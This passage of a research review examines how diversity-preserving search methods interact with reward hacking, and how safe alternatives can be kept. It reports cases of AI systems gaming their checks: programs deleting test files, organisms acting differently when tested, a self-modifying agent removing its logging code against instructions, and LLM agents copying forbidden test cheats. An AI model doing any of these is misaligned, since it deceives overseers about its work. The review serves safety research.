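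The results could differ at larger budgets. Xing and colleagues found published runs ranging from about 150 model calls to 204,800 candidates. Oved and colleagues' comparison stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens, depending on the task. Moalla and colleagues point to OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, in which about 10,000 agents exchanged messages for 88 hours, and leave open how a simple loop should work at that scale.

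Restarted searches also share one model's biases, as parallel samples do. With Llama-3.1-8B on the Heilbronn problem, none of ten OpenEvolve runs, at 512 calls each, produced a valid arrangement of points. The sixteen failures on Erdős problem 125 are another example.

In such cases, changing the task can help more than changing the search. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve a prompt with expert hints about circle packing, it matched its published result in all three runs, but in only one of three without the hints. On another problem, where lower scores are better, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods had stopped at 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482.

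## Diverse populations when the score can be cheated

The comparisons so far treat a higher score as a better result, but a search can raise its score without solving the problem, as it did with the program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way the score's designer did not intend. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes this as routine in current AI systems, which hardcode the answers to test cases, train on test data or play down problems in their work.

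A diverse population can keep legitimate solutions alongside ones that exploit the score. But the rules that protect unusual solutions protect both kinds, so the effect of diversity depends on the method.

### Cheats in evolved systems

Reward hacking is much older than reasoning models. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) present 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. They think the most common surprise in the field is a gap between what a researcher meant to select for and what the fitness function measures. They picked the anecdotes from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how cheats arise but not how often.

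GenProg is a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In some experiments, a program's fitness depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers inspected them by hand and found they were still broken. One program had deleted all the text files when it ran. With nothing left to compare against, the test function gave a perfect score to that program and to the rest of the population.

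In another story, Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to block any mutation that made them replicate faster, so the system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

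Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but organisms evolved to sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication and sometimes skip them. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster outside it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

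Zhang and colleagues report a more recent case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code. They asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used, and scored each agent with a detector that looked for special markers in its log. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. But every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent, so a cheating agent can keep producing descendants, as can its ancestors that did not cheat.

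### Sharing favours a new cheat

Suppose the best honest solution to a problem scores 60 and a cheat scores 100. With fitness-proportional selection alone, the ratio of cheats to honest solutions grows by two thirds every generation. With fitness sharing, if the two are far enough apart to be in separate niches, a population of 100 settles at about 62 cheats and 38 honest solutions. The number of honest solutions falls with each additional kind of cheat, to about 17 with three unrelated cheats that each score 100, and about 6 with ten.

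Sharing also helps each new cheat get started, because it limits a cheat only after the cheat has become common. When one cheat and one honest solution are in balance, every candidate has a shared fitness of 1.6. A single copy of a second, different cheat has no neighbours, so it keeps its full fitness of 100, and on average its copies fill about 38 of the next 100 places.

The same thing can happen in training. In the earlier example of uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning, five rollouts succeeded with one strategy and a lone rollout with another. If the lone rollout had fooled the verifier, its advantage would be +0.58, compared with +0.12 for each honest success. Plain GRPO would give all six the same advantage, and the more common honest strategy would tend to become even more common. When a verifier returns only 1 or 0, narrowing can therefore suppress a rare cheat, and a method that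 prevents narrowing can preserve it. This protection fails if the cheat also works on problems that the model can't solve honestly, because the cheat then earns more reward overall.

Exploration also determines whether a cheat appears during training. In the Price-equation analysis by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that correlates with reward can't spread if none of the model's outputs have it. If an exploration bonus raises a cheat's probability per rollout from 0.1% to 1%, the share of groups of 16 rollouts that contain it rises from 1.6% to 15%.

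Replay can make a cheat permanent. If the verifier accepts a cheat, Re:Max stores it as a correct mode, and the theorem that no stored mode can vanish applies to it too. ModeBench uses exact verifiers, so its results don't test this.

### Local competition contains a cheat until the final choice

With deterministic crowding, a cheat can normally displace only its own parents. This protects honest solutions in other niches, but not the one the cheat came from. A program that hardcodes the answer to one difficult test may differ from an honest program by only a few lines, so the two compete directly and the cheat replaces the honest program. Clearing has the same weakness, because a high-scoring cheat sets the fitness of every honest solution within its radius to zero.

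Suppose ten independent lineages each have a 20% chance of ending in a cheat. If cheats score highest and the user takes the highest-scoring answer, the user gets a cheat 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 20% for a single lineage. Best-of-N sampling has the same problem. On average, eight of the ten lineages still end in honest answers, but the user needs something other than the score to find them.

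Separation also assumes that one candidate can't affect another's score. The GenProg program violated that assumption when it deleted files that the whole population depended on. Giving each candidate its own copy of the test files would have limited the damage to the program that deleted them.

### Novelty search moves from one cheat to the next

Pure novelty search does not directly reward high scores, but it still selects cheats when their behaviour is new, as it often is. As similar cases enter the archive, a cheat becomes less novel and the search moves on, possibly to another cheat. The search therefore collects different exploits instead of filling the population with one. Adding a fitness term restores the direct reward for cheating, so the search favours cheats that are both new and high-scoring.

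A collection of exploits is useful for finding flaws in a test. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which Robert Feldt evolved control software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. Suspiciously good solutions appeared almost at once. They produced forces too large for the simulator to store, and it sometimes recorded these forces as zero, so a violent stop could count as a perfectly gentle one. Feldt used evolution guided by fitness, not novelty search, but the results led him to propose using evolution to test software.

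Models can also cheat the measure of novelty. In the experiments with DARLING, a model earned its diversity bonus by switching languages. Correcting the score would not have fixed this, because the flaw was in the rule for deciding which solutions were different.

### A four-cell archive

MAP-Elites protects the solution in each cell from competition with those in other cells, but a cheat can still enter a cell if it has the right features. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, the tests for a faulty sorting program checked only whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

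Suppose an archive sorts such programs by length (short or long) and by structure (loop or recursion). It starts with an honest program in each cell, with scores between 60 and 90. The cheat scores 100. Adding unused code makes it longer, and adding a pointless recursive call changes its structure:

| Stage | Short, loop | Long, loop | Short, recursive | Long, recursive | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
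| Start | Honest, 70 | Honest, 90 | Honest, 60 | Honest, 80 | 300 |
| Cheat found | Cheat, 100 | Honest, 90 | Honest, 60 | Honest, 80 | 330 |
| Unused code added | Cheat, 100 | Cheat, 100 | Honest, 60 | Honest, 80 | 340 |
| Recursive call added | Cheat, 100 | Cheat, 100 | Cheat, 100 | Honest, 80 | 380 |
| Both added | Cheat, 100 | Cheat, 100 | Cheat, 100 | Cheat, 100 | 400 |

At the end, the archive contains no program that sorts. Coverage is still 100% and the QD-score has risen by a third, so the archive looks healthy by both of the usual measures. A language model could easily make these changes, because they require no progress on the task.

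The outcome changes if a feature describes something the cheat can't imitate. Suppose we replace the length feature with one that records whether the output has as many items as the input. The empty-list program can now fill only the two cells for outputs with missing items. The best honest programs, with scores of 90 and 80, stay in the other two. The QD-score falls to 370, but the archive is more useful.

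That feature stops only some cheats. A program that fills the list with copies of the first item also returns a list of the right length in the right order, so it could take the two remaining cells. The designer needs a feature that separates honest solutions from the cheats the search finds, but doesn't need to predict every cheat. Constraint methods instead reject any solution that breaks a rule, whatever its score.

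An honest program with a perfect score is safer, because a cheat with the same score can't replace it under the standard rule. Other tie-breaking rules can remove this protection. For example, EliteReplay breaks ties in favor of shorter queries, and a query that states the expected answer may be very short.

Searching every cell can also turn up solutions that the designer thought impossible. Antoine Cully's team used MAP-Elites to find ways for a six-legged robot to walk, with the share of time each foot touched the ground as the features. They expected the cell for no foot contact to stay empty, but the search found a robot that flipped over and walked on its elbows. In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot's gripper so it could not open or close. MAP-Elites found ways to force the gripper open by striking a box, which made it grasp the box. Whether such a solution counts as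 a cheat depends on what it is for. Walking on elbows is useful to a robot with damaged feet, but forcing the gripper open defeated the point of disabling it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, a cheat spreads through copies or descendants of the solution that uses it. Language-model agents can also imitate a cheat after reading it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models.

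Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which only a forbidden cheat could pass. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 team agents did.

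Of the agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat was often enough, raising the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in another team's experiment.

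Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission, and that agents also get a method from the code itself. Correct code always failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat could show agents how to pass it.

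Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem. When the second problem had an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, so most of the effect depended on continuing the same conversation.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not explain the whole gap, because seeing honest teammates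 fail also raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate experiment. None of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on a second problem.

Warnings reduced cheating, especially before a cheat had been accepted. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. After a cheat had been accepted, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

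### What this implies for islands

Even without imitation, migration can spread a cheat. Suppose each of four islands has a 5% chance of finding a cheat in each of five periods, and a cheat always takes over its island. If the islands are isolated, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one has no cheat at the end. If every cheat migrates to all the islands after each period, a single discovery takes over all four, and the chance falls to 36%. Migration also spreads good solutions, however, and isolation prevents that too.

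Vaid's results suggest a further danger for searches run by language models, though this is an inference, because the experiments did not involve evolutionary search. If a migrant program that cheats appears in the prompts for new programs on its island, it could lead the model to write many more cheats, even if the migrant has no advantage in selection. Labelling the migrant as rejected might not be enough, so it would be safer to check migrants before they reach a prompt and remove the rejected ones. Starting new conversations might also limit how much cheating carries over from one problem to the next.

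The shape of the network may also affect how far cheating spreads. In Vaid's experiment, cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly connected networks and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other. This fits the idea that long-range links spread a cheat faster, but the experiment had little power to detect the difference.

The effect in a real search could be weaker or stronger. Vaid's agents could not pass the faulty test honestly, while a program search usually leaves room for honest improvement. But their instructions explicitly forbade the cheat, and a prompt that asks only for a higher score may not.

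### Varied tasks and varied solutions

Training can also produce a model that looks for whatever its grader rewards, instead of learning a separate trick for each task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures this by training two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims about what the grader rewards. The difference in how the copies then behave on the same task shows how far the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

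The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish the job only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training.

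When Højmark and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. A cheat that a diversity method preserves during training might therefore affect behaviour on other tasks, though the team did not test such methods.

The effect of reinforcement learning may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not reproduce the effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, so we can't tell from these two results which difference matters.

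More varied training tasks could make reward-seeking more likely. Van der Weij and colleagues introduced a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's December 2026 paper. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

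A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each environment has its own trick, which starts out 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking. Each unit of training multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in that environment by e, about 2.7. With ten units divided equally among D environments, each trick gets 10/D units of practice. Reward-seeking works everywhere, so it gets all ten:

| Number of environments, D | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
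|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking relative to each trick | 0.001 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 8.1 |

The calculation assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment transfers fully to the others. It also leaves out the honest general strategy of doing each task as intended, which would get the same ten units. Varied training therefore doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over honesty. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where the grader rewards something other than the intended behaviour. If the grader is always right, the two strategies can produce identical outputs, and Højmark and colleagues point out that training then cannot penalise reward-seeking.

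This prediction is about variety of tasks, whereas niching and replay usually preserve variety of solutions to the same task. DéjàQ is closer to the first case because its archive holds problems. Keeping three methods for one mathematics problem doesn't expose the model to new environments, so the argument gives no reason to expect either more or less reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model could use the quadratic formula on one attempt and factoring on the next, and a descriptor based on mathematical strategy would record two modes without showing that both attempts were meant to satisfy the grader.

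## Keeping safe alternatives alive

A safe alternative is an acceptable solution or behaviour that a search could still produce even though another scores higher. For example, a search that has found a cheat may still contain an honest solution with a lower score.

Suppose a company asks an AI system to speed up its nightly backup and scores each program by its running time. One program takes 25 minutes because it skips the check that the copies are readable. Another keeps the check and takes 40 minutes. The safe alternative can exist at three levels:

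| Level | The safe alternative | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate in a search | The 40-minute program | A faster program replaces it |
| A behaviour of a trained model | The model's tendency to write programs that keep the check | Training makes it less probable |
| An agent or model in a population | An agent, or an earlier version of the model, that reliably keeps the check | The developer deletes it |

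Keeping the file preserves a program or a whole model, but a behaviour within a model has no separate file, so any update to the model can change it.

The argument for protecting safe alternatives with diversity methods has five premises:

1. An acceptable solution may score below an unacceptable one.
2. Plain selection then removes it.
3. Once it is rare, it is hard to recover.
4. Niching can retain it.
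5. Someone can recognise it and switch to it.

### From a lower score to a lost solution

Safe solutions score lower when safety uses a resource that the score measures, as the backup check uses time. *Safety Tax*, a study cited in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), found that safety training reduces reasoning performance. But safety and reasoning don't always conflict. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared ways to make reasoning models safer and found that reinforcement learning gave the best safety results, as well as better reasoning than supervised fine-tuning. If the safe solutions also score highest, ordinary selection keeps them without niching.

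If an honest solution scores 60 and a cheat scores 100, as in the earlier example, fitness-proportional selection shrinks the honest solution's share of the population from half to 0.6% in ten generations. Real systems that improve themselves also tend to become less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety declined in every model that trained on its own data, and that the losses accumulated over time. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that safety also declined in agents that only stored and reused past experience, with no change to the model's weights.

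*SEABench* (2026) objects that comparing agents before and after self-improvement doesn't show that self-improvement caused the failures. Even if self-improvement did cause them, selection might not be the reason. According to *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. This can happen without an unsafe solution outscoring a safe one. It is closer to forgetting, which niching among current candidates would not prevent.

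A behaviour that has become rare is hard to recover by training because it seldom appears in rollouts. Even a behaviour that is common at the start can be lost. Moussa and colleagues found that training sometimes converged on an approach to a database question that the base model had rarely used. Searches at test time can narrow too. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), seven language models repeatedly modified programs without any selection, and the programs still converged on a limited range of structures. Further edits may therefore not recover a lost solution, although the experiment used a small, restricted programming language.

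But a language model will probably add the backup check back if someone asks for it, even when no candidate still has it. A developer can also keep an earlier version of the model, which takes only storage, though that version may be worse at new tasks. Either way, the developer has to notice that something is missing. The third premise is therefore most plausible for safe approaches that nobody thought to ask for.

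### Retaining a solution that earns less

The evidence that diversity methods can retain solutions comes from work on correct solutions. EliteReplay preserved about 60% of the base model's strategies, and d'Aliberti and colleagues proved that, in an idealised model, replay keeps stored modes from vanishing. Moussa and colleagues also tracked each of the base model's most common strategies on the BIRD database questions. The share of questions on which a strategy appeared fell by up to 28 percentage points with other training methods and by at most nine with EliteReplay.

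In these experiments, all correct solutions earned the same reward. A safe alternative earns less, so replay has to work against selection. The softmax model shows how much it can retain. Suppose a model has one unsafe behaviour with a reward of 1 and one safe behaviour with a reward of 0.6. Without replay, the safe behaviour's probability p falls towards zero. If training replays only the safe behaviour, with weight λ, its parameter changes at the rate

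dz/dt = (1 − p)(λ − 0.4p).

The two forces balance at p = λ/0.4. With λ = 0.05, the model uses the safe behaviour in 12.5% of attempts. A larger reward gap lowers this share, while setting λ to 0.4 or more would make the model use the safe behaviour in every attempt. A real model uses the same weights for different behaviours, so the actual share could be quite different.

Retention also depends on how the method sorts solutions. An archive that sorts backup programs by length and programming language would replace the 40-minute program with a 25-minute program of similar length in the same language. Variety can be harmful if it includes unsafe behaviour. *Beyond SFT* found that reinforcement learning for safety made unsafe reasoning less varied, with fewer branches that could continue into harmful text. A method that restored variety everywhere might bring those branches back.

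### Why availability matters for filtering

A filter can select a safe candidate only if the search has produced one. The pass@k formula gives the chance of this, with p now the probability that a single attempt is safe. At p = 0.2, eight attempts include at least one safe candidate 83% of the time. At p = 0.01, that falls to 8%, and reaching 83% would take 178 attempts.

Like a faulty verifier, a faulty filter is least reliable when good candidates are rare. Suppose the filter accepts every safe candidate and 5% of unsafe ones, and unsafe candidates always score higher than safe ones. The user makes eight attempts, then picks an accepted candidate either at random or by highest score.

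| Chance that an attempt is safe | Choice among accepted candidates | Safe result | Unsafe result | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Random | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| 0.2 | Highest score | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 0.01 | Random | 7% | 32% | 61% |
| 0.01 | Highest score | 5% | 33% | 61% |

With the same filter, a safe result goes from being several times as likely as an unsafe one to being several times less likely.

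These figures apply to a single task. As with pass@k, an average over tasks can be misleading. If a model always acts safely on 20% of tasks and never on the rest, eight attempts per task will include a safe one on only that 20%.

*LCO* (2026) describes a system that filters an agent's possible outputs in this way. A language model writes several candidates, combines the best ones and revises the weakest. Safety is part of each candidate's fitness. GPT-4o then ranks the results. If every candidate violates the safety constraints, the system stops without choosing one. That works well where doing nothing is acceptable, but a system that often stops may not be useful.

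### A robot with 13,000 ways to walk

The clearest example of a system recovering by switching to a stored alternative comes from robotics. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. The features were the share of time each leg touched the ground, as in the search that found the elbow-walking robot. Each leg had five levels, which gave 15,625 cells. The search ran in simulation before the robot was put to use, and filled about 13,000 of the cells, each with the fastest gait it could find.

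When the robot's speed drops, it picks a promising gait from the archive, tries it for a few seconds and measures its speed. A statistical model then updates the predicted speed of that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relies on a broken leg fails, the model also lowers the predicted speeds of other gaits that use the leg in the same way. The robot stops searching when a tested gait reaches more than 90% of the best speed predicted for any gait in the archive. If the best prediction is 0.25 metres per second, a gait measured at 0.23 is good enough.

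The team tested four kinds of damage and a makeshift repair, with 40 trials of the whole procedure for each:

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait after adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot took a median of eight attempts and 66 seconds to adapt. It did not need to know what was broken. Without the archive, the same kind of statistical search, applied directly to the 36 numbers that define a gait, found no working gait. Results were similar when the researchers chose six features at random from a list of 63.

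The method depends on failures being measurable and trials being quick and fairly harmless, and these conditions often don't hold for safety. A robot's loss of speed can be measured, but skipping the backup check improves the score, so there is no signal to switch. A robot can also try eight gaits in a minute, but a company can't safely test eight backup programs by waiting to see which one loses its data.

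Even for robots, recovering performance is not the same as staying safe. Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, applied the method to a simulated humanoid robot that had to crawl after damage. A trial counted as unsafe if the total force at the robot's points of contact exceeded a threshold. They compared three ways to choose the next trial:

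| What the robot looks for | Median unsafe trials out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Speed only | About 29 |
| Speed and low force, as two separate goals | More than 22 |
| Speed, with low force as a constraint | Fewer than 10 for three kinds of damage, 14 for the fourth |

The constrained version multiplies each gait's expected improvement in speed by the estimated probability that it is safe. Suppose one gait has an expected improvement of 0.10 and a 20% chance of being safe, while another has an expected improvement of 0.04 and a 90% chance. They score 0.020 and 0.036, so the robot tries the second. This version also found faster safe gaits than the other two, though for one kind of damage the difference could have been due to chance. It still made several unsafe trials, which may be too many for an expensive robot.

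*Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2026) describes a similar method for language-model agents. An agent that stops making progress returns to its last checkpoint and switches to a different planning policy from an archive. But an agent making good progress through an unsafe shortcut would not trigger the switch, so a safety version would need a separate signal.

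### Acceptability as a condition

Subtracting a penalty from the scores of unsafe solutions can protect safe ones, but it is hard to know how large the penalty should be. Suppose a backup program scores one point for each minute it saves compared with an hour. The safe program scores 20 and the unsafe one scores 35. A penalty of 10 is too small to put the unsafe program behind, but a penalty of 20 is enough. However, another unsafe program that skips a check and finishes in 10 minutes would still beat the safe one, scoring 30 even after the larger penalty.

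Constraint methods avoid this trade-off by making acceptability a requirement. The simplest is minimal-criterion novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*. It gives a score of zero to any candidate that fails the criterion and scores the rest by novelty. The idea comes from nature, where every successful organism has to survive and reproduce but can do so in many ways.

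*Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) tested the method on designs for houses in a simulated world. Ordinary novelty search found about 181 novel houses, but average fitness in its population was only 0.033. Requiring a fitness of at least 0.1 or 0.2 reduced the number of novel houses to about 62, while average fitness gradually rose. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a version that raises the required fitness during the search, so the designer doesn't have to set it in advance. The criterion still has to measure the right thing, because among the backup programs, a rising speed requirement would exclude the safe one first.

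#### Two populations

Giving every unacceptable candidate the same score also removes candidates that need only a small repair. Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, keep infeasible candidates, which violate at least one constraint, in a separate population. Feasible candidates compete on their score alone, and infeasible ones compete only on how close they are to meeting the constraints. Parents breed within their own population, but each child joins whichever population it qualifies for.

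In the backup example, the 25-minute program would join the infeasible population, where speed doesn't count and it wouldn't compete with the safe 40-minute program. If one of its descendants restored the check and took 30 minutes, that descendant would move to the feasible population and outperform the 40-minute program.

Kimbrough and colleagues tested the method on a problem with three continuous variables and four yes-or-no choices. By generation 136, the method had come within about 0.5% of the best possible value. The infeasible population of 50 continued to produce about three feasible children per generation. On another problem, the infeasible population kept moving towards feasibility, which allowed the method to find its first feasible solution after more than 2,500 generations.

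Selection moved both populations towards the boundary between feasible and infeasible solutions, where the best solution often lies. This is efficient when the constraints are exact. But a safety test usually has some error, and solutions near its limit are the most likely to be unsafe in practice.

Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2013), in *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search*, compared both approaches on maps for strategy games. A feasible map has suitable numbers of bases and resources, all connected by paths. About 3% of random small maps were feasible, compared with only 13 in a million large ones. They ran each method 20 times with a population of 100. The two-population versions gave the feasible population at least half of all offspring.

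| Method | Small maps: feasible at the end | Small maps: diversity | Large maps: runs that found a feasible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary novelty search | 16 | 0.52 | 14 |
| Minimal criterion | 97 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Two populations, infeasible maps selected for novelty | 49 | 0.52 | 11 |
| Two populations, infeasible maps selected for closeness to feasibility | 52 | 0.47 | 20 |

The minimal criterion produced the most feasible small maps, but they were the least varied. On large maps, it usually had no feasible candidate to start from, so every candidate scored zero and the search was random. The table shows runs that made new maps mainly by recombining two parents. But when the search used only mutation, all four methods found feasible large maps in every run.

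Starting from a known feasible map also solved the problem. This is encouraging for safety because developers often already have a safe solution, such as the company's existing backup program. If they don't, the fourth method needs a measure of how far a candidate is from being safe, which a judge that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't provide.

#### Constraints in every cell

Constrained MAP-Elites combines the two-population method with an archive. Khalifa, Lee and colleagues (2018) used it in *Talakat* to design levels for games in which the player dodges dense patterns of bullets. They first tried plain MAP-Elites, but some levels created millions of bullet sources in a fraction of a second and slowed the search too much. In the constrained version, each cell holds up to 50 levels, divided between a feasible and an infeasible population. When a cell is full, the algorithm removes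 infeasible levels first.

A level was feasible if it stayed below a maximum number of bullet sources and had at least ten bullets on screen for more than half the time. Khalifa and colleagues ran nine 24-hour searches, each with a simulated player of different skill. The searches produced a range of levels that their players could survive, and those with faster-reacting players produced levels that needed more changes of direction. One search found far fewer good levels than the others, for unknown reasons. The paper gives no numerical comparison with plain MAP-Elites.

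The earlier archive of sorting programs, where a cheat always returned an empty list, shows how a condition differs from a feature. Adding the number of output items as a feature saved the honest programs in two of the four cells. A condition that the output contain exactly the same items as the input would save them in all four, because the cheat could never compete with them.

In contrast, *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems* (2019) uses the size of each constraint violation as a feature. The archive then shows how much a user could gain by relaxing a constraint. This is useful when a manager might agree to exceed a budget, but with a strict safety rule it would fill part of the archive with solutions that nobody should use.

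### Unsafe solutions in the archive

An archive can also preserve unsafe solutions, such as cheats that become elites. In the softmax example, replaying only the safe behaviour kept it in 12.5% of attempts. If the archive also contains the unsafe behaviour and replays both equally, the safe share falls to about 6%. The chance that eight attempts include at least one safe one then falls from 66% to 38%.

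The simplest way to keep safe alternatives is to check solutions before storing them. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) describes a search that stores every valid program regardless of its score. That search checks validity, not safety, but the same rule with a safety check would keep the slow backup program and reject the fast one.

This protection depends on how accurate the check is. If one in a thousand unsafe programs passes and the search tests 10,000 of them, about ten will enter the archive, where their high scores help them replace safe ones. Two-population search could make this worse, because it selects infeasible candidates for getting closer to passing, which may lead it to exploit any flaw in the check. A second check that plays no part in the search could catch some of these programs before anyone uses them.

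Rejected material can still be useful if it stays separate from the solutions the system uses. *Self-ReSET* (2026) stores the beginnings of unsafe reasoning so that a model can practise recovering from them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming, which builds an archive of varied prompts that lead language models to misbehave. Including such material in a program search's prompts would be riskier, since Vaid's agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them.

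Checking entries one at a time may also miss their combined effect. The household agents in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* built their memories only from harmless tasks, but the researchers still had to test the agents afterwards to see whether they had become less safe.

### Tests on language models

No one appears to have directly tested whether niching or a quality-diversity archive preserves safe behaviour in a language model when unsafe behaviour scores higher. The case that they would rests on analogies with robots and game design, and on results about correct solutions rather than safe ones. *Rainbow Teaming* applies quality-diversity search to safety, but it collects attacks instead of safe responses.

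The closest experiments use replay to stop a model from forgetting its safety training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* trained Mistral and Llama models on code generation, German summaries and science questions, in six orders. After training on the tasks alone, both models became easier to provoke into harmful responses. The paper also cites earlier work in which replay reduced harmful responses after training on one new task, with little loss of performance on that task.

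However, the model in that earlier work refused more harmless requests than after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that refused everything would count as safe in a test of harmful responses, but it would not give the company a working backup program. So a test of safe alternatives would have to measure whether the model can still complete the task safely, and in how many different ways.
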